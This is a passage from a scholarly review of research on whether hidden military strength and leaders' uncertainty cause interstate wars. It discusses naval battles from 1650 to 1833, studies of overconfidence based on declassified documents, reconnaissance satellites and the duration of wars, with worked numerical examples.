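Reed's finding that equal pairs have more disputes is harder to reconcile with Bas and Schub's result, but the two do not strictly conflict, because the balance of strength within a pair can differ from the balance in the system around it. Two equal neighbours may border a dominant power that has promised to defend one of them, which makes the outcome of a war between them easy to predict. In the example of A and B, with strengths of 15 and 5, the pair is unequal, but the outcome of a war is unpredictable if strong outsiders might join.

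But if no outsider is likely to intervene, equal strength makes the winner harder to predict, and caution should then make equal pairs more peaceful. If equal pairs still have more disputes, something else about them must outweigh that caution. Reed suggests private information. Gibler suggests the unsettled borders that equal neighbours often inherit, and if he is right, parity itself may have no effect.

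A third possibility is that governments find equal opponents more threatening. In *Power, Uncertainty, and War Duration*, Irajpanah (2023) analysed the language of 188 National Intelligence Estimates, the formal assessments that US intelligence agencies write for policymakers. Analysts were at least as uncertain about evenly matched adversaries as about unequal ones, and considered the evenly matched ones more dangerous. A government that feels threatened may mobilize or issue warnings, and so appear in the dispute data, even if it does not want to gamble on a war.

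Researchers could separate these explanations by putting both levels, the pair of states and the international system, into the same model. *Accounting for Extra-Dyadic Sources of International Outcomes* (Bas, Orsun and Schub, 2018) recommends adding the wider international setting to studies of pairs, since leaders take it into account. Researchers could compare equal and unequal pairs at the same level of system uncertainty while controlling for disputed territory. If prudence works between two states as it appears to work across the system, equal pairs should have fewer disputes than unequal ones. If they still have more, private information or a greater sense of threat would be a better explanation than unsettled borders.

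## Studies that measure what decision-makers knew or believed

Secret treaties and the distribution of power indicate what leaders could have known, but not what they believed. Archives may not reveal their beliefs either. Lindsey (2016), in *Essays on Information and Conflict*, notes that after nearly a century of research, historians still disagree about whether German leaders in 1914 expected a swift victory in the west. Records of crises that ended peacefully are usually thinner. Four projects have tried to measure beliefs in other ways, using naval battles, published estimates of military strength, declassified documents and a statistical model with two unseen causes.

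### Battles that either fleet could refuse

Lindsey studied British naval battles between 1650 and 1833, when a commander who disliked his odds could usually try to sail away. A retreating fleet gave up only open water, and ships were so similar across fleets that a pursuer could never be sure of catching its target. Navies rarely punished commanders for avoiding a bad fight. Captain Savage Mostyn, for example, declined to engage two French ships when he was alone. After a letter mocked his conduct, he demanded a court martial, which cleared him in 1745, and he later became an admiral.

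Each commander could roughly count the enemy's ships and guns, but he knew more about his own crews than about the enemy's. If a visibly weaker fleet chose to fight, it probably had an advantage that its opponent could not see. So in what Lindsey calls mutual battles, where both sides chose to fight, the number of guns should be a poor predictor of who won. It should be a better predictor in one-sided battles, where one fleet was trapped or tried to flee and failed.

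In Lindsey's model, if retreat costs nothing, a commander fights when his own strength exceeds the average strength he expects of the enemy plus the cost of battle. Suppose fleet A appears to have strength 10, fleet B appears to have strength 8, and the cost is 1. A then fights if its actual strength is above 9, and B fights if its actual strength is above 11. The table shows the fleets' average actual strength when they fight.

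| Visible strength of A and B | Average actual strength in a mutual battle | Average actual strength if B is trapped |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 8 | 19 and 19 | 19 and 8 |
| 16 and 8 | 25 and 25 | 25 and 8 |
| 24 and 8 | 33 and 33 | 33 and 8 |

When A looks three times as strong as B, B accepts battle only about 4 percent of the time, when B is far stronger than it looks. A therefore has no advantage in the battles that both sides accept.

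These figures depend on an assumption about what each side does not know. Lindsey uses the distribution that adds the least information beyond the average. For a strength that cannot be negative, this is the exponential distribution, which allows a fleet to be several times as strong as it looks. That is hard to believe when the enemy can count its guns. If each fleet's actual strength is instead equally likely to be anywhere within 50 percent of its visible strength, the visible gap of 2 in the first row shrinks to 0.5 in a mutual battle. The safer prediction is that visible strength matters less in mutual battles but still matters.

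The setting also avoids an objection from Fey and Ramsay's *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007). If either side can always avoid a war, A's willingness to fight matters only when B is also willing, so A should infer from B's willingness that A has misjudged the odds. But a fleet could not always escape. Suppose a pursuer has an even chance of catching a fleet that flees. A's decision to fight then raises the chance of a battle from 50 to 100 percent if B wants to fight, and from 0 to 50 percent if B wants to flee. Because the increase is the same in both cases, A does not need to work out what B's choice reveals, and two sensible commanders can both choose battle.

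Lindsey found 92 battles with at least four ships on each side and classed 34 of them as mutual. In 20 others, one fleet tried to flee and failed. In the remaining 38, one fleet was escorting a convoy, had no room to escape or had orders to fight whatever the odds. Lindsey measured a side's visible strength mainly by its share of all the guns present, and its success mainly by the share of enemy ships it sank or captured.

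In the one-sided battles, a fleet with 60 percent of the guns took about 30 percentage points more of the enemy's ships than a fleet with 40 percent did. In the mutual battles, the difference was under 3 points. If guns were simply a bad measure of strength, they would have predicted the results poorly in both groups.

The near-zero figure for mutual battles is imprecise, though. A rough calculation from Lindsey's standard errors gives a 95 percent interval of about −14 to 19 points. The difference between the two groups was also not statistically significant in two further tests, which did not adjust losses for fleet size. In the abstract of the later journal article, which appeared in Marginal Revolution's *British naval commanders were somewhat rational in avoiding battles* (2019), the claim is only that visible strength was "substantially less predictive" in mutual battles.

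Tactics might explain part of the contrast. In about a third of the 92 battles, neither side lost more ships than the other. If most of these were mutual battles in which the two lines never fought at close range, guns could have predicted little about which side lost more ships in mutual battles, whatever the commanders knew. A stronger fleet may also find it easier to use its advantage against an enemy that is trapped or running away.

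Lindsey also used the outcomes of the naval battles to test whether the commanders' optimism was reasonable. The outcomes suggest that commanders judged their chances well. When only one side had chosen to fight, that side took 45 percent of the enemy's ships on average, after subtracting its own losses. The secret-alliance study cannot test whether optimism was reasonable, because a state might overrate the help it will get from a secret ally. Lindsey raises the same concern about Brian Lai's 2004 finding that crises are more likely to end in war when states mobilize secretly.

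Good results do not prove that the commanders were fully rational, because in the model a commander who never thinks about what the enemy's choice reveals behaves just like one who does. Serena (2019), in *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism*, calls such neglect "informational naivety" and compares it to overpaying at an auction by ignoring what the other bidders' lower bids imply about the object's value.

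### Admirals and governments

Lindsey argues that these decisions resembled decisions about war. The commanders were senior, and at least a third of the battles caused more than 1,000 casualties. One of the admirals, the Duke of York, later became King James II.

But the wars had already begun, and the admirals had nothing to bargain over. A weaker fleet could not surrender a few ships in exchange for safety, because nothing would have made the stronger fleet honor the deal. An admiral could only fight or leave, and he lost almost nothing by leaving, whereas a government that backs out of a dispute usually gives something up. Similarly, Lindsey left land battles out of the study because an army that retreats loses territory and perhaps its best position.

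Governments also sometimes fight for reasons that have little to do with the odds. Before the Battle of Beachy Head in 1690, the Earl of Torrington had 56 English and Dutch ships against 75 French ones, and his council of war agreed unanimously to avoid battle. The government feared unrest at home if the fleet did not fight, so the Queen ordered him to engage, and he lost badly. Lindsey classes a battle fought under such an order as one-sided. In a study of wars, it would be much harder to identify the governments that felt they had no choice.

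Admirals' decisions are therefore a fair model of how hidden advantages can lead two well-informed sides to fight, but they don't represent bargaining well, and in the theory war results from failures in bargaining.

### How well outsiders can judge a state's strength

Governments have to judge the military strength of whole countries. Kaplow and Gartzke (2021), in *The Determinants of Uncertainty in International Relations*, asked what makes these judgements more or less uncertain. They derived new measures of uncertainty from publicly available estimates of national military capabilities. They then tested whether uncertainty depends on the characteristics of the state being assessed and on the wider strategic environment.

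Public estimates can reveal uncertainty when two sources give different figures for the same army, or when one source later revises its own figure. If one yearbook lists 400,000 soldiers and another lists 500,000, a rival that relies on them has reason to be unsure.

Disagreement among outsiders is closer to private information than outcome uncertainty is. A government normally knows how many soldiers it has, so if outsiders cannot agree on the number, the government probably knows something they do not.

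The approach assumes that governments and the compilers of public estimates find the same things hard to judge. An intelligence service may have much better information than a yearbook, and its advantage may be greater for some countries than for others. Outsiders can also agree with one another and still be wrong. Russian leaders in 1904 were almost certain that they would beat Japan, so a measure based on disagreement among them would have shown little uncertainty.

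The type of forces may matter as well as their number. Gartzke and Lindsay argue in *The Influence of Sea Power on Politics* that the mobility and stealth of navies contribute to states misjudging the local balance of power. A rival may know how many ships a state has but not how many will reach a particular fight.

Kaplow and Gartzke set out to explain uncertainty, and their article does not show whether states that are harder to assess fight more often. Kaplow's CV lists a paper they presented on that question between 2013 and 2015, *Testing the Role of Uncertainty in Conflict*, but no published version.

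### Justified and unjustified certainty

Russia's mistake in 1904 was being too certain. Robert Schub, who co-wrote the secret-alliance study, uses "overprecision" to mean being more certain than the evidence warrants. In *Are You Certain?*, he argues that certainty about an opponent makes peace more likely if the evidence justifies it, but can make war more likely if it does not.

The first worked example shows how both can be true. A did better to offer 30 instead of 60 whenever B was more than 40 percent likely to be weak, and a strong B rejected 30 and fought.

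| Chance that B is weak, on the evidence | Chance that A believes | A's offer | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 30 | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 30 | 10% |
| 35% | 35% | 60 | 0% |
| 35% | 90% | 30 | 65% |

A would sound equally confident in the second and fourth rows. Better evidence reduces the risk of war from 50 to 10 percent, while unjustified confidence raises it from 0 to 65 percent. But overprecision does not always lead to war. If A were wrongly convinced that B was strong, it would offer 60 and avoid war.

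Schub tested the argument on 44 occasions when the United States could have used force, from the Eisenhower to the Ford administration. He collected about 850 texts from declassified meeting records and memos, and used a dictionary of terms to score how certain the speakers were. The score does not measure whether their certainty was justified, so Schub inferred this from who was involved. He expected less overprecision when State Department officials took part and when the president had combat experience.

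As predicted, greater certainty was more dangerous when the State Department had little involvement or the president had never been in combat. Both differences were statistically significant at the 5 percent level. But 44 occasions are few for a model with six kinds of control variable. The president also helps decide who takes part, and one who has already decided to fight may leave out the diplomats and hear only from people who sound sure. The documents cover only the American side, so they cannot show whether optimism was mutual.

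A certainty score may also include doubts that have nothing to do with the opponent. Schub's example is a memo that Defense Secretary Laird sent to President Nixon in April 1969, after North Korea shot down an American EC-121 aircraft. Laird preferred a strike by carrier aircraft to one by B-52 bombers, partly because world opinion might find B-52s less acceptable, a concern unrelated to how strong he thought North Korea was.

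Schub's later article, *Informing the Leader* (2022), uses a larger set of documents, 5,400 texts from American Cold War crises, to study how an adviser's position affects the advice a president receives. State Department officials talked more about the opponent's politics and expressed more uncertainty than other advisers did. They were as likely as Defense Department officials to favour aggressive policies. The article does not test whether certainty leads to war.

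Schub found that political topics carry more uncertainty than military ones, which offers another way to interpret the earlier result. If State Department officials sound less sure because they discuss harder questions, they may not be better judges of evidence. Leaving them out of discussions could still be dangerous, because the president would hear mostly about what is easiest to know. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, President Bush received limited advice from the officials best placed to assess Iraqi politics, and his administration wrongly expected stability to return quickly.

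The finding also suggests that hidden military strength may be a smaller problem than hidden resolve. Schub argues that governments can often observe an opponent's forces, but its unity and willingness to accept losses are harder to see. Seven years after American combat troops arrived in Vietnam, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was surprised that the North Vietnamese "seem to be able to take unlimited losses". Schub allows for exceptions, such as deliberate secrecy and the quality of commanders. Fearon doubted that leaders in a crisis often learn something new about an opponent's capabilities, and the general pattern supports him.

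Measuring overprecision directly requires many estimates whose accuracy can be checked. As Friedman (2025) explains in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a general who sees a 70 percent chance of victory and then loses may just have been unlucky, but generals who make the same estimate before many battles should win about 70 percent of them if their estimates are accurate. Friedman analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners, and found the officials overwhelmingly overconfident.

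This supports Schub's premise that overprecision is common, even among people with a strong incentive to be accurate. It does not show that officials make the same errors in a crisis, when colleagues can challenge them and the stakes are higher. Two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance, so overprecision may vary between governments and over time.

### Two unseen routes to conflict

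The last project, Alam's *Uncertainty and International Conflict*, tries to estimate uncertainty without direct evidence of what leaders believed. It models the start of a conflict as the product of two hidden processes, one that creates information problems and one that creates commitment problems. Statisticians call this partial observability because the researcher can see that a conflict began but not which process was responsible.

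Suppose either problem is enough to start a conflict and the two arise independently. If the chance of an information problem is 10 percent and the chance of a commitment problem is 20 percent, neither occurs in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent of cases, so conflict occurs in the other 28 percent. Swapping the two chances would give the same total.

A researcher can separate the two processes only with facts that each affect just one of them. The difficulty of observing a state's forces might affect only information, and the speed of a shift in power might affect only commitment. The next table groups pairs of states by these two facts and gives two sets of hidden probabilities that fit the same conflict rates.

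| Forces hard to observe? | Power shifting fast? | Rate of conflict | First version: information, commitment | Second version: information, commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 28% | 10%, 20% | 0%, 28% |
| No | Yes | 55% | 10%, 50% | 0%, 55% |
| Yes | No | 52% | 40%, 20% | 33%, 28% |
| Yes | Yes | 70% | 40%, 50% | 33%, 55% |

In the first version, information problems cause some conflicts even when forces are easy to observe, while in the second they cause none. More data on these four groups could not show which version is right. To find out, the researcher would have to assume a particular mathematical relationship between each fact and each problem, or find a group of states known to be free of one problem.

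The two problems may also be related, since tense rivals could easily have both. Alam studies how the two processes depend on each other using copulas, functions that join separate probability distributions into one. But the researcher never observes either process on its own, so the estimate of that dependence also relies on assumptions about the model's form.

It is even harder to decide whether a fact is evidence of mutual optimism or of a commitment problem. A rapid military build-up, for example, shifts power and may also make a state's strength harder to judge, so it could cause conflict in both ways. Lindsey thinks the two processes can't be tested separately with data on states, partly because models that combine them make different predictions from models of either one alone.

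Alam's outline describes the method but gives no estimates. Any estimates would need an independent check, because the model's measure of uncertainty depends partly on whether a conflict occurred. This is close to the circular reasoning that Gartzke warned about when he argued that the cause of war is unobservable. Kaplow and Gartzke's measures could provide that check, since they come from estimates of military strength and not from records of conflict. If Alam's estimates of information problems were highest for states whose forces outsiders struggle to assess, that would be some evidence that the model measures uncertainty.

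## Reconnaissance satellites and the effect of making forces visible

If hidden strength causes conflict, a technology that lets governments see each other's forces should reduce it. In the first worked example, where A thought B was 80 percent likely to be weak, a satellite that always showed whether B was weak or strong would remove the 20 percent risk of war.

Real satellites reveal only part of a country's strength, because they can photograph tanks and airfields but not training, morale or secret treaties. In this example, if the satellite reveals a strong B half the time and never makes a weak B look strong, the risk of war falls from 20 to 10 percent.

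Partial information can also make war more likely. If A initially thinks B is only 35 percent likely to be weak, it offers 60 and there is no war. With the same satellite, A sees proof of strength in about a third of cases. When it sees none, it raises its estimate of the chance that B is weak to 52 percent and switches to the low offer of 30. Any strong B that the satellite missed will then fight, so the risk of war rises from zero to 32.5 percent. The theory therefore predicts less conflict if satellites reveal most of what matters, but makes no firm prediction if they reveal only a little.

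### Satellite owners and serious disputes

Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, compared data on which countries had reconnaissance satellites with records of militarized interstate disputes from 1950 to 2010. They studied pairs of states and distinguished the potential aggressor from the potential target, so the United States and Cuba make up two cases, one with each country as the potential aggressor.

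Their outcome is a high-casualty dispute, which is closer to war than the outcome in the main test of secret alliances. This choice also fits their theory that new technology usually changes the deals states make rather than whether they fight, which may be why researchers have found it so hard to link technology to war.

They found that serious disputes were significantly less likely when either the potential aggressor or the potential target had reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was especially strong when both did. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they describe a narrower result, that countries with satellites are less likely to be attacked in major disputes. They say the finding holds after accounting for measured power, distance, alliances and ongoing rivalries.

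The abstract and the Lowy article give the direction of the effect and its statistical significance, but not its size. The size matters because serious disputes are rare. If a country has 20 potential attackers and each has a 0.1 percent chance a year of starting a serious dispute with it, halving that risk would prevent one such dispute per century.

### Revealing strength and removing surprise

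A satellite might prevent a war by giving a government a better estimate of its opponent's strength before they bargain. It might also prevent one by revealing preparations for an attack in time for the defender to respond. Either effect would produce the pattern that Early and Gartzke found, but only the first would directly support the theory that hidden strength causes war.

*Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) explains why a state might reveal its strength in one situation and not in another. In September 1862, during the American Civil War, a Confederate army of about 24,000 surrounded a much smaller Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky. The Union commander, John Wilder, refused to surrender because the Confederates might have been bluffing about their numbers. A Confederate general then let him ride along their lines and count the guns, and Wilder gave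 up without a battle. Showing him the army did the Confederates little harm, since he was in no position to use what he learned.

Revealing strength hurts a state more when its opponent can use the information to prepare. In Lindsey's model, the result of a war depends partly on whether the defender has prepared for the attack that comes. Suppose B wins 60 percent of the time if it surprises A and 40 percent if A is ready. The prize is worth 100, and each side loses 10 by fighting. If B proves what it can do, A prepares, and a settlement that splits the savings from avoiding war evenly gives B 40. If B keeps its plan secret and expects to achieve surprise three times out of four, its chance of winning is 55 percent and war is worth 45 to it. B would therefore rather fight than prove its strength, even if proof requires no resources. A could keep the peace by offering 45, but it may offer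 less if it doubts that B has such a plan.

In this model, war can also follow when a state overestimates its opponent, because the state may spread its forces to guard against attacks the opponent could never carry out. Before invading Sicily in 1943, the Allies tricked Germany into believing they had a large army in the eastern Mediterranean ready to attack Greece. Germany moved forces away from Sicily, which made the invasion easier. Pictures of the eastern Mediterranean could have exposed the deception by showing that the Allies were weaker there than Germany believed.

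The advantage of a surprise attack can prevent a deal even when two states know each other's exact strength. Suppose A and B are equally strong, and whichever attacks first by surprise wins 65 percent of the time. With the same prize and costs, each expects 55 from striking first, and no split of the prize gives both that much. If satellites give enough warning to cut the attacker's chance of winning to 50 percent, each expects only 40 from attacking, and any split that gives each state between 40 and 60 leaves neither with a reason to attack. Fearon treated this as a commitment problem, because neither state can credibly promise not to attack first. If satellites work in this way, the finding is evidence about commitment problems more than about hidden strength.

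Early and Gartzke favour the loss of surprise as the explanation. In the Lowy article, they point out that satellites spy in the open. A country that discovers a human spy can remove him, but it can do little about a satellite overhead. A government planning an attack therefore knows that others are watching, and they argue that a surprise attack loses much of its value when the target expects it. A state that expects to see an attack coming also has less reason to strike first out of fear.

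Their answer to the objection that satellites also help attackers is closer to bargaining theory. A government that learns of an enemy's weak point from a spy cannot threaten to exploit it, because the enemy would then repair it, so the government may be tempted to attack while the secret lasts. The advantage from satellites is public and hard to remove, so the weaker side can take it into account and make concessions.

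### Tests that could distinguish the two explanations

Serious disputes are rarer when the potential target owns reconnaissance satellites, but also when the potential aggressor does. The loss of surprise alone can't easily explain this. If it were the only cause, the target's satellites should matter most, because the aggressor's satellites give the target no warning and may even help the aggressor choose where to strike. Another possible explanation is better estimates of strength, which could prevent a war whichever side has them, because a potential aggressor that sees a strong defence may reduce its demands. The concessions that Early and Gartzke describe could also explain the finding, or the states that own satellites may be powerful enough to get what they want without much fighting.

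The speed at which satellites return pictures can also be used to test whether any peaceful effect comes from better estimates of military strength or from the loss of surprise. The first American reconnaissance satellites, which began returning pictures in 1960, dropped their film to earth in capsules. Analysts could use the film to count missile silos, but it often arrived too late to warn of an attack. From the end of 1976, a new type of American satellite could transmit images almost immediately. If better estimates keep the peace, the effect should have appeared with the film satellites. If the loss of surprise is the reason, the effect should be much stronger for states with fast transmission, and anything that speeds up analysis of the images, including AI, should strengthen it further.

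Researchers could also compare types of attack. A large ground invasion requires a build-up that is hard to hide, but a state can launch an air raid or missile strike from bases it uses every day. The loss of surprise should therefore prevent more invasions than air raids. Better estimates of military strength should reduce both, as long as satellites can count the forces involved.

Data on minor disputes would also help distinguish the two explanations. With better estimates, states should less often demand more than their opponents will concede, which should prevent many small confrontations as well as serious ones. The loss of surprise gives no reason to expect fewer threats and troop movements, and might even lead to more, since a government that cannot hide a build-up may decide to use it as a threat. If satellites were associated with fewer deadly disputes but as many minor ones as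 before, that would favour the explanation based on surprise.

### Arms control and exposed weaknesses

Satellites may also have reduced tension by making arms control possible. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that a state will accept limits on weapons only if it can detect cheating, but that inspections can reveal other military secrets. Satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union count missiles in fixed silos without sending inspectors. Coe and Vaynman think this is why the SALT I talks, which produced limits on nuclear weapons in 1972, succeeded after similar talks in 1964 had failed. Satellites could not reliably track missiles on mobile launchers, so the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspections.

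A treaty of this kind could make serious disputes less likely by limiting an arms race. In the data, this would look like an effect of owning satellites, particularly when both states own them, even though neither side had become better at judging who would win a war or at detecting an attack.

Coe and Vaynman also show why being visible can be dangerous. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed international inspections because some of its stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level" that was acceptable only while other countries did not know. In the simplest bargaining model, a weak state that is exposed gets a worse deal but is not attacked. But if the state could soon correct the weakness, an opponent that saw it might prefer to attack at once.

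### Rich, powerful and nuclear-armed owners

Countries do not acquire satellites at random. The United States had its first working reconnaissance satellites in 1960, the Soviet Union in 1962 and China in the mid-1970s. All three had nuclear weapons before they had satellites. In 1980 they were still the only owners, so there were only three pairs in which both states had them. Early and Gartzke report their strongest effect for such pairs, but nuclear deterrence would also be strongest there.

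Nuclear weapons could make satellites appear to halve the risk of a serious dispute even if satellites had no effect. Suppose a nuclear-armed target has a 0.1 percent chance of a serious dispute with a given state in a given year, and any other target has a 0.3 percent chance. If the target is nuclear-armed in 80 percent of the observations where it owns satellites and in 5 percent of the rest, the average risk is 0.14 percent for owners and 0.29 percent for non-owners.

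Controlling for power, distance, alliances and rivalries solves only part of this problem. Early and Gartzke do not mention nuclear weapons among the controls in the Lowy article, and CINC scores do not count them. CINC scores are also a weak control for power, so they may leave much of the difference between satellite owners and non-owners unexplained. Even if nuclear weapons have little effect on who starts disputes, as Huth, Bennett and Gelpi found for great powers, they might still prevent disputes from becoming deadly, and Early and Gartzke count deadly disputes.

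Countries that have only nuclear weapons or only reconnaissance satellites would help to separate the effects of the two. Pakistan has nuclear weapons but has long depended on others for much of its imagery, while Japan and Germany have reconnaissance satellites but no nuclear weapons. However, Japan and Germany are also rich and under American protection, which complicates the comparison. A more convincing test would compare the same pair of states before and after one of them acquired satellites, using year effects to remove worldwide changes. Failed launches might be even more useful, because governments whose launches failed wanted a satellite as much as those whose launches succeeded, but there are probably too few failures for a precise estimate.

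Many countries without satellites still see satellite images. The United States shares them with its allies, and companies began selling high-resolution images around 2000. If these images help keep the peace, counting such countries as having no access to them makes the measured effect of owning satellites too small. Early and Gartzke write on the political science site Good Authority that a limited test of commercial imagery also found less aggression.

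This is useful evidence because countries can buy satellite images without being rich or nuclear-armed. But the images went on sale to many countries at about the same time and were widely available only in the last decade of the data, so other changes in world politics could explain the result. Publishing such images may also increase tension. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* argues that leaders have less political and strategic freedom in handling such discoveries now that governments have lost their near-monopoly on them.

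### Build-ups that everyone could see

Pictures of Russian troops gathering near Ukraine's border were public for months before Russia invaded in February 2022. In January, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that Russia could not achieve strategic surprise and that the size of the force it would need without surprise "could give Putin pause". They added that satellites show what a state is doing but not why. After the invasion, they wrote in 360info, a research news service, that Putin had used the visible build-up to make demands and that many observers had thought he was bluffing. They concluded that a deterrent that generally works can still fail sometimes. The case fits the distinction that Fearon and Schub both draw between a state's forces and its willingness to use them, since Russia's forces were much easier to see than its willingness.

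The Space Diplomacy Newsletter's *Militaries of the World, China Too Can See You Coming* (2026) argues that satellite imagery does not deter great powers. In one of its examples, the Chinese company MizarVision tracked the American build-up in the Middle East and publicised it worldwide before the United States struck Iran in 2026. Warning may make little difference when the attacker is so much stronger that it does not need surprise. But examples of attacks that went ahead in full view cannot show how often satellites deter, because they leave out attacks that governments abandoned or never planned for fear of being seen. Early and Gartzke's sample includes pairs of states that stayed at peace, so it can address how often satellites deter, provided that the peace was not due to the satellite owners' wealth, power or nuclear weapons.

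## Whether uncertainty makes wars and disputes last longer

Fighting can reveal how well an army is trained and led, which satellites cannot photograph. If hidden strength causes wars, each battle should help reduce the uncertainty, and the two sides should settle once they roughly agree on who would win. Many political scientists therefore expect wars that begin with more uncertainty to last longer.

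In the first worked example, A made the low offer as long as it thought B was more than 40 percent likely to be weak. Suppose B is in fact strong, that a strong B wins 70 percent of battles and a weak B 40 percent, and that A applies the same cut-off after every battle. If A starts out 80 percent sure that B is weak, B has to win four battles in a row before A offers enough. If A starts at 50 percent, B has to win only one. A is more uncertain, in the ordinary sense, when it starts at 50 percent, yet the war is shorter. The length of a war depends on how wrong a state is at the start and how much it can learn from each battle.

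A battle can also mislead A, like a satellite that shows only part of B's strength. If A wins a border skirmish, it may become confident enough to make a low offer instead of a high one, and a strong B will refuse it. *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) proves that this can happen to a rational state. New evidence about relative strength makes peace more likely in the very long run, but can make war more likely before that.

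### How a duration model works

Studies of the length of wars estimate the hazard, the chance that an ongoing war will end in the next month. If the hazard stays at 20 percent, 26 percent of wars last more than six months, and the average war lasts five months. If it stays at 10 percent, 53 percent last more than six months, and the average is ten months.

The hazard for a group of wars can fall even if each war's hazard is constant. Suppose 50 of 100 wars have a hazard of 30 percent and the other 50 have one of 5 percent.

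| Months since the start | Wars still going | Share of these that end in the next month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 17.5% |
| 6 | 43 | 8.5% |
| 12 | 28 | 5.6% |

Wars that are easy to end finish sooner, so the wars that remain are harder to end on average, even if no single war has become harder to end. A researcher who cannot tell the easy wars from the hard ones might wrongly conclude that fighting makes the sides less willing to settle.

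### Slantchev's 104 wars

D. Scott Bennett and Allan Stam's *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985* (1996) set the early benchmark, using 17 variables, including military strategy, terrain and the balance of capabilities. Slantchev's *How Initiators End Their Wars* (2004) tested the newer theory that states learn by fighting. He tested four hypotheses on 104 interstate wars from 1816 to 1991: uncertainty makes wars longer, states that start wars do worse the longer the wars last, information gained during a war outweighs what was known before it, and stronger initiators are slower to change their estimates. He reports support for all four.

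Slantchev's *How Initiators End Their Wars?* (2003), a set of slides from the year before the article, gives the detailed estimates. The average war lasted 14 months, but half were over within 5.6 months. He measured uncertainty by military parity, which is one minus the ratio of the difference between the two armies' sizes to their sum. Two equal armies score 1, and an army facing one half its size scores 0.67. In his model, each condition multiplies a war's expected length by a fixed factor. The coefficient for parity is 1.17, so a war between equal armies should last about 3.2 times as long as one between extremely unequal armies. The standard error is 0.54, which gives a 95 percent interval from 1.1 to 9.3 times.

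To see what this means for particular wars, suppose half of all wars at zero parity end within three months.

| Ratio of the armies | Parity score | Half of such wars end within | Still going after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 0.18 | 3.7 months | 18% |
| 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 6.5 months | 31% |
| 1 to 1 | 1.00 | 9.7 months | 43% |

Terrain had the clearest association with the length of wars. Wars that democracies started lasted less than half as long as others, and each additional state in a war made it about 15 percent longer.

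Slantchev's predictions had a median error of 3.8 months, against 5.1 months for Bennett and Stam's model, although the two studies cover slightly different periods. His model is much worse at predicting very long wars, so parity does little to explain them. The longest war lasted 103 months, while the longest prediction was 52 months, and the model underestimated the length of one war by nearly eight years.

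### Parity may only measure how long it takes to win

Parity is a weak proxy for private information. It is also a problem in studies of duration because a strong army needs less time to defeat a weak one, even if both sides knew from the beginning how the war would go. Ramsay (2008), in *Settling It on the Field*, calls this the "All but Over" hypothesis and traces it to Clausewitz and to Bennett and Stam. It predicts the same pattern as Slantchev's first hypothesis but does not require either side to learn anything.

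Another of Slantchev's estimates supports this simpler explanation. He expected uncertainty about resources, like uncertainty about armies, to lengthen wars, but the coefficient for parity in reserves is not statistically significant (−0.68, with a standard error of 0.53). Reserves take months to mobilize, so they have less effect on how quickly one army can overrun another. Irajpanah's analysis of American intelligence estimates gives only limited support to Slantchev's use of parity to measure uncertainty, because it does not show that analysts' uncertainty rises with parity.

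In *What Determines the Duration of War?*, the biologist Briffa (2014) applied a test from research on animal fights that separates the winner's strength from the loser's. If a fight ends when the weaker side realizes it is weaker, a stronger winner should shorten it, because the difference is easier to notice. If each side holds out until it has suffered all it can bear, a stronger loser should lengthen the fight, and the winner's strength should not shorten it. In 44 wars between two states from 1823 to 2003, duration increased with the power of both the winner and the loser. Briffa concluded that attrition settles wars, and found no evidence that the two sides settle by comparing their capabilities.

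The sample leaves out coalitions and wars without a clear winner. Many of the wars it omits may have ended because both sides learned that neither could win. Large states may also fight over bigger stakes. Still, Briffa's result is hard to reconcile with a theory in which wars end as soon as the weaker side realizes it is weaker.

### Long wars and the terms of peace

Slantchev sorted the wars by whether the initiator was defeated (11 wars), made concessions (30), made gains (37) or won outright (26). He then used each war's predicted length to help explain how it ended. He estimates that an initiator with a 50 percent chance of outright victory in a war expected to last 6 months has only about a 24 percent chance in one expected to last 24 months. He attributes this to the initiator gradually learning, as its opponent holds out, that it must offer better terms.

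However, the predicted length is based entirely on conditions before the war, and terrain is one of the main ones. Mountains that slow an invasion also help the defender, so a war predicted to be long may go badly for the initiator even if neither side learns anything.

The evidence that wartime information outweighs pre-war information has a similar weakness. Slantchev measured new information by each side's rate of losses. Initiators with heavy relative losses tended to do badly even with large reserves, and those with light losses tended to do well even with small reserves. The complete model predicted 61 percent of outcomes correctly, compared with 36 percent for always guessing the most common one. But an army losing soldiers much faster than its enemy is usually losing the war, whatever its government believes.

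### What happens after each battle

A study with one observation per war cannot show whether governments respond to events at the front. Ramsay instead studied individual battles, using a US Army database of twentieth-century engagements. He distinguished two kinds of learning. If governments learn from battles who would win, the chance of peace should keep rising as information accumulates. If they learn who is bluffing, it should rise at first and then fall, because the bluffers soon give up and the remaining wars are between states that would have fought anyway. Ramsay found support for many common claims about how wars end, but his data mostly cover wars involving Western powers and Israel, and contain no naval battles. For example, his record of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 ends at Mukden and omits the destruction of the Russian fleet at Tsushima.

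Two later datasets cover far more wars. Weisiger (2016), in *Learning from the Battlefield*, estimated when each participant's battle deaths occurred in every interstate war in the standard list. Settlement was more likely after more extensive fighting, and states were more likely to make concessions when their battlefield results had got worse. Short bursts of intense fighting did not make settlement more likely, as they should have if heavy losses were enough to make leaders settle.

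*Interstate War Battle dataset (1823–2003)* (Min 2021) records the dates and winners of 1,708 battles in 97 wars. Min used these data to compare the informational theory with ripeness theory, which holds that states negotiate when they are stuck in a costly stalemate. A negotiated settlement became more likely with new battlefield outcomes and less likely with stagnation, which Min calls suggestive evidence for the informational theory.

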